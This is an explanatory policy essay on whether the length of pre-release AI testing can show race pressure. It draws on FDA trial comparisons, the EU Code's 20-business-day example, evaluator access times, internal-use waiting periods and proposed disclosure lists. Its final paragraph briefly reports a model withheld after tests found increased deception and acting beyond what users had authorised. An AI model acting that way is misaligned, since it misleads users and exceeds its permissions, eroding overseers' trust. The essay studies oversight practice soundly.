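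Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in their COVID-19 vaccine trial, and Moderna enrolled about 30,000. Most trials that support FDA drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. For the vaccine trials, the FDA asked for at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants. Following 44,000 people for two months gives about 7,300 person-years, while following 1,000 patients for six months gives 500. The trials also ended sooner because the virus happened to be spreading fast, so enough participants caught it for the companies to compare the vaccine and placebo groups.

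The larger trials could not fully make up for the shorter follow-up. Two months of data can't show how well a vaccine protects people after eight months, however many people take part. The trials were also likely to miss very rare side effects. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 50,000, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has only a 36% chance of including a case. In 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors recognised a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Once the vaccines were authorised, the companies also offered them to participants who had received the placebo, which limited longer-term comparisons between the two groups.

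### Reading AI launch dates

Most reported AI testing times are calendar durations, which the drug and vaccine evidence suggests are a poor guide to effort or pressure. Working hours, the number of test runs and which steps testers ran in parallel would show more about effort. To judge pressure, it would help to know how often testing ends just before a deadline managers had already set.

Suppose two developers each release five models and test them for 20 days on average. At the first, the tests last 14, 17, 20, 22 and 27 days. Testers finish between a week before the planned launch and ten days after it, and the company moves the launch when they finish late. At the second, the tests last 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 days, and managers approve every model the day before its planned launch. The model tested for eight days reached the testers 12 days late. The averages are identical, but at the second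 company the launch date determines when testing ends.

OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before the final tests, so that launch resembles the second company's. But bunching is a pattern across many decisions, and a single launch can't establish it. Bunching alone also wouldn't prove that the tests were inadequate, since testers may use all the time they are given. A record of the serious faults they were still finding in the last days would help settle whether the tests were adequate.

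Bunching can also happen without competition. The FDA has no rival, yet its approvals bunched before legal deadlines and holidays. AI companies might similarly rush to finish tests before a conference, the end of a financial quarter or the Christmas break. Evidence of race pressure would have to show something more, such as approvals that bunch more before rivals' expected launches than before these ordinary dates.

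### Where the comparison fails

The FDA's review period starts after human trials, which typically last five to ten years, when a company submits an application that may run to 100,000 pages. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the time between receiving test results and deciding on a release, so a 10-month drug review is not a benchmark for how long testers should have with a model.

The FDA also doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. Its deadline puts its funding and reputation at risk, while an AI company that delays a release loses its own sales. *Certified Safe* (2024) called for serious consideration of "approval regulation" for frontier AI, in which developers would need a regulator's permission. In late 2026, though, American developers still decided for themselves when to release a model. They can also move a launch date privately, whereas a drug's deadline follows from its application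 date and a published rule.

Drug and vaccine trials measure outcomes chosen in advance, such as infections or deaths, and the product stays the same throughout. During AI testing, both the model and the tests often change, so two testing periods of equal length may involve very different work.

AI models differ from drugs most in what happens after release. Researchers could link approval dates to harm because the FDA collects reports on each drug for years. Downing and colleagues followed drugs for a median of 11.7 years, and the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. AI companies often replace a frontier model within a year, and it is much harder to trace a harm to one model than to one drug. Even with complete launch records, researchers might find bunching long before they could tell whether the hurried models did more damage.

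## Could disclosure and minimum periods make testing time a usable measure?

Testing time would be better evidence of race pressure if companies published a few dates and some measure of the work done between them. Existing rules and standards cover some of this information, but much of it goes only to regulators. Several proposals from 2026 would set a minimum wait. A minimum would probably give testers more time, but it would make testing time a worse sign of pressure, because hurried companies would all report the minimum.

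### The EU's 20 business days

The best-known figure comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the example of "a period of at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Every signatory must consider the systemic risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

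The four-week figure is an example, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. The right length depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. The promise covers the developer's own teams, and a separate clause extends it to external evaluators. The promise applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the EU market. The time clause does not prohibit staff from using the model internally during those four weeks.

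CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties are binding, but developers can meet them in other ways. The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the 20-day figure.

The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It also needs no external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know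 of no other change that makes it more dangerous. The Code seems to prevent companies from exempting a long series of slightly better models this way, since a model launched after July 2025 can be the point of comparison only if it went through the full assessment itself.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators received, which should include their time. The report is due by launch, but the Office can let a developer acting in good faith send it up to 15 business days late, provided an interim version arrives without delay. The interim version has to justify the release but doesn't have to cover evaluators' resources, so the regulator might not learn how long testing lasted until three weeks after customers got the model.

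The public may never learn a model's testing time. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers should publish high-level summaries of these reports if that is needed to reduce risks. The AI Office may therefore have, or be able to request, the best collection of testing times. It could publish a yearly count of models that were tested for fewer than 20 business days. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, so readers might guess which ones had rushed. A count would still be better than newspaper reports based on anonymous sources.

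### What evaluators' own standards cover

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, has the same number but a narrower scope. According to the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions, which also include enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. An evaluator could cite these conditions when turning down an offer of four days, but developers don't have to accept them.

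STREAM, a standard for reporting test results, covers a different period. One item on its checklist is whether the developer states "the length of time allowed for interpreting results before deployment". The checklist applies to the part of a system card that deals with benchmarks of chemical and biological danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard, published as *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere.

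Few other published documents include a question about this period. STREAM also covers which exact versions testers used, how many times they ran each test, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. A developer could answer "two days" and get full marks on the timing item, because the checklist measures the quality of the report and sets no minimum testing time. McCaslin and colleagues mention "aggressive commercial schedules" as a reason for a common format, since staff who know in advance what to record make fewer errors when rushed.

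### How recent releases compare

We know how much time outside evaluators had for at least eight models released since the Code came out. Only METR's access to GPT-5 met the benchmark of 20 business days, and it lasted exactly that long. METR's evaluation took three weeks, so GPT-5 meets the benchmark only if we count access time rather than evaluation time. For the other seven models, the known periods are about two weeks or less.

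This shows that four weeks is far from normal for outside evaluators, but it doesn't prove that seven models fell short of the Code. The developers' own teams may have had 20 days, other outsiders may have had longer, and some of the models may have been similar enough to an earlier one to qualify for the exemption.

Developers also count time differently. For o3, OpenAI's system card put METR's work at 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". Both are correct if OpenAI counted business days, but a reader who compared o3's 15 days with GPT-5's 28 calendar days would think the time had nearly doubled.

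It is harder to find out how long managers had to consider the results. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch, so managers had at most six days to consider them before customers got the model. METR's timeline doesn't include when OpenAI decided to go ahead.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

The waiting periods that companies and commentators debated in late 2026 mostly apply to a model's use inside the company rather than its public release. annawang's proposal on LessWrong would delay internal use until after a set number of days of safety testing. Dario Amodei's proposals are narrower and would restrict only the use of a new model in research that makes later models more capable.

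In his November essay, Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to lengthen it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when training ends. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

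None of this sets a minimum time for testing before release. Under the 14-day rule as Amodei describes it, Anthropic could sell a new model on the third day if its tests were complete. A rule that gave evaluators 20 business days before launch would prevent that, but engineers could still use the model to build its successor from the first day, which the 14-day rule is meant to prevent.

The 14-day wait may also have little effect, depending on which date counts as the end of training. The invented developer finishes its main training run on 2 March, lets engineers use an early checkpoint from 1 April, and saves the final one on 20 June. If the wait starts on 2 March, it ends more than two weeks before anyone uses the model. If it starts on 20 June, it lasts until 4 July, but engineers have already used earlier checkpoints for more than two months. The rule slows this developer only if it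 also covers those checkpoints.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short. Assuming that six more generations of models remain before people can no longer stop AI from improving itself, he calculates that the rule would add 84 days in total. The same calculation for Amodei's recommended period gives 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that considers longer waits necessary should adopt them even if its rivals don't.

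His assumption that no progress happens during the wait is generous, because in practice the company would carry on with its previous model. Suppose that model doubles the speed of its research and the new one would raise the speed to 2.2 times. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so it loses 1.3 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose about eight. If the new model would raise the speed to four times, the company would lose 7 days in the shorter wait and 45 in the longer one. A fixed wait therefore sets a company back only slightly when models improve in small steps and much more when they improve in large ones, which is roughly what someone worried about runaway self-improvement would want.

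OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages separated by safety reviews rather than fixed periods: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and wider release. This avoids idle waiting, but a review can take an afternoon or a month. If OpenAI published the date each model passed each review, outsiders would know how long the model spent at each stage.

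### Objections to a fixed minimum

A common objection is that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited. President Trump has used this argument in favour of lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In response, Amodei proposes widening the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He argues that this would give American companies room to take more care.

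How much a delay shortens a lead depends on what has to wait. Four weeks of testing before release would take up at most a sixth of a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's estimate, and less if training of the next model continued during the tests. A 90-day limit on AI research would affect the lead more directly, although it would shorten it by less than 90 days as long as the old model remained useful. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on AI research than against longer tests.

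Another worry is that models could wait in a queue for weeks without anyone testing them, and that their long testing windows would look like caution. *What Should Be Done*, a post by a former White House staffer, describes something like this in the United States in mid-2026. An executive order had set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, but in his account it worked as a licensing scheme whose requirements nobody knew. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Meanwhile, staff at the government's testing centre were reportedly under orders to stop work.

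A fixed minimum with published criteria would avoid some of this, because a developer would know when the wait ends and what the model has to pass. More testers would also help. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory tests by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Its list of elements for such a law includes a power to block dangerous models but no minimum testing period. If legislators also gave the agency a deadline, approvals would probably bunch just before it, as they did at the FDA.

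The shortage of evaluators is a serious constraint. An organisation with two teams, each working 240 days a year, can carry out 120 four-day evaluations or 24 20-day evaluations a year. That might be enough for major models if launches were spread evenly, but Anthropic and OpenAI each released one on 5 February 2026. To give both a 20-day evaluation before launch, an outside group with a single team would have had to start one about four weeks before the other. Charnock and colleagues add that longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to supervise it. They suggest standard terms to save negotiating time and a single contact person for each evaluation.

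A minimum could also discourage late repairs. Suppose all 20 days must be spent on the version that customers will get, and testers find a moderate fault on day 18. If fixing it restarts the 20 days, the launch slips by almost four weeks, and managers may decide to release the model with the fault. The EU Code largely avoids this problem. Signatories have to update their assessment before they release a materially changed model, but they don't need to repeat the parts that still apply. Testers could spend most of the period on earlier checkpoints and use the last days to rerun the tests that the fix might affect.

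### How to game a testing period

Every measure of testing time has a start and an end that the developer controls. The table shows how a company could make each period look longer without lying or doing more testing.

| Period | How to lengthen it without more testing | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| End of training to release | Count from the end of pretraining, although further training went on for months | Dates of the later training runs |
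| First internal use to release | Count from a brief trial by a few engineers | Records of who used the model, and for what |
| External access to release | Hand over a weak early version, or strictly limit the number of requests | The version and the number of completed test runs |
| Final checkpoint to release | Save the final version early, then change its safeguards or tools | A list of changes since the tests |
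| Test results to release decision | Collect "preliminary" results early and leave the launch date alone | What managers changed because of the results |

Another weakness of a wait before internal use is that someone must decide what kind of work the model is doing. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that the company itself decides what counts as this work and what counts as capabilities research. The distinction is hard to make even in good faith, because an engineer who uses the new model to repair the software that tests it may also be improving software that trains the next one.

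A developer can prove which version testers had without revealing the model. On the first day of testing, the developer gives an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's file, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file changes. At launch, the auditor compares it with the fingerprint of the released version. Matching fingerprints show that the two files are identical. If the fingerprints differ, the auditor can't tell from them whether the developer made a small change to the model's behavior or retrained it for a month, so the developer would still have to describe the changes.

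The easiest way for a company to get around a minimum testing period is to spread the same work over more days. Suppose two testers need ten days, or 160 hours in total, to do the work a company wants. If a law requires 20 days, the company can ask them for the same 160 hours over four weeks. The longer period has some value, because testers get time to think and can let slow tests finish. But someone who saw only the number of days would conclude that the testing had doubled.

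### What a minimum does to the signal

Suppose each company would choose a testing time of t* if left alone, and a law sets a minimum of m. The time that outsiders observe is then

T = max(t*, m)

If four companies would otherwise test for 5, 12, 18 and 30 business days, a 20-day minimum would lead them to report 20, 20, 20 and 30. The law would give testers at three of the companies more time, but nobody could see from the reports that one company wanted to stop after a week.

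If competition then intensifies and every company wants to halve its testing, the times they would choose fall to 2.5, 6, 9 and 15 days, and their average drops from about 16 to 8. The observed average falls only from 22.5 to 20. Someone tracking testing times would see a small change at one company and miss that the other three also wanted to halve their testing.

If the law set a minimum testing period, some evidence of race pressure would appear in measures other than testing time. Companies under pressure might ask for more exemptions, describe more of their models as similar to earlier ones, launch on the first day the law allows, or assign fewer people to each test. These would be worth recording, though they are harder to count than days.

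A minimum testing period may still be good policy. If it covers all the close competitors, it removes some of the race pressure that testing time was meant to measure. Lawmakers who mainly want safer models could reasonably accept a worse indicator in return, while those who want to know whether companies are racing would learn more from disclosure.

### A short disclosure list

Seven items would cover most of what is missing. The table lists them for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. It is one of the better documented models because of its system card and the access times that miclchen collected. A dash means that neither source, as described here, gives the detail.

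| What to disclose | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Dates of the end of pretraining, first internal use, each tester's access and the final checkpoint | Apollo Research got checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. The UK institute had three working days and the US centre a one-week window. – for the rest |
| Which version each tester had | Anthropic tested several checkpoints, some without safeguards. Apollo had two |
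| Staff hours and computing power | – |
| Tests that someone planned or wanted but did not finish | Apollo gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop |
| Changes to the model after the tests | – |
| Time from results to the release decision | – |
| When managers set the launch date, and when they changed it | – |

The entry on unfinished tests is the most informative. Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days (eight business days) before the launch, and miclchen notes that its real testing window was shorter. An ordinary list of testing times would record this as "up to 12 days", but Apollo gave up on a formal assessment, which is much better evidence that the time was too short for the work.

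The items that could explain Anthropic's time pressure with this model are blank. Disclosing two dates would do much to show whether managers had set the 5 February launch date months earlier or moved the launch forward in response to a rival.

Most of the list would be easy to compile, because companies already have the dates in their records. Staff hours would take more effort, but a rough figure for each group of testers would be enough. Computing power and launch plans are commercially sensitive, though a launch plan has little value to a rival after the launch. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the system card. The same arrangement could work for trade secrets.

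Outsiders would also need someone to check the entries. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and test results. They could presumably confirm when OpenAI saved a checkpoint. They would find it harder to report when managers chose a launch date, because they may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may tell readers so.

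A common form would make the entries comparable. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, and that body would be an obvious place to agree on the form. The form should include models that a company decides not to release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. Because the model has no release date, it has no testing window, and a table of testing times would leave out one of the clearest cases of a company acting on its test results.
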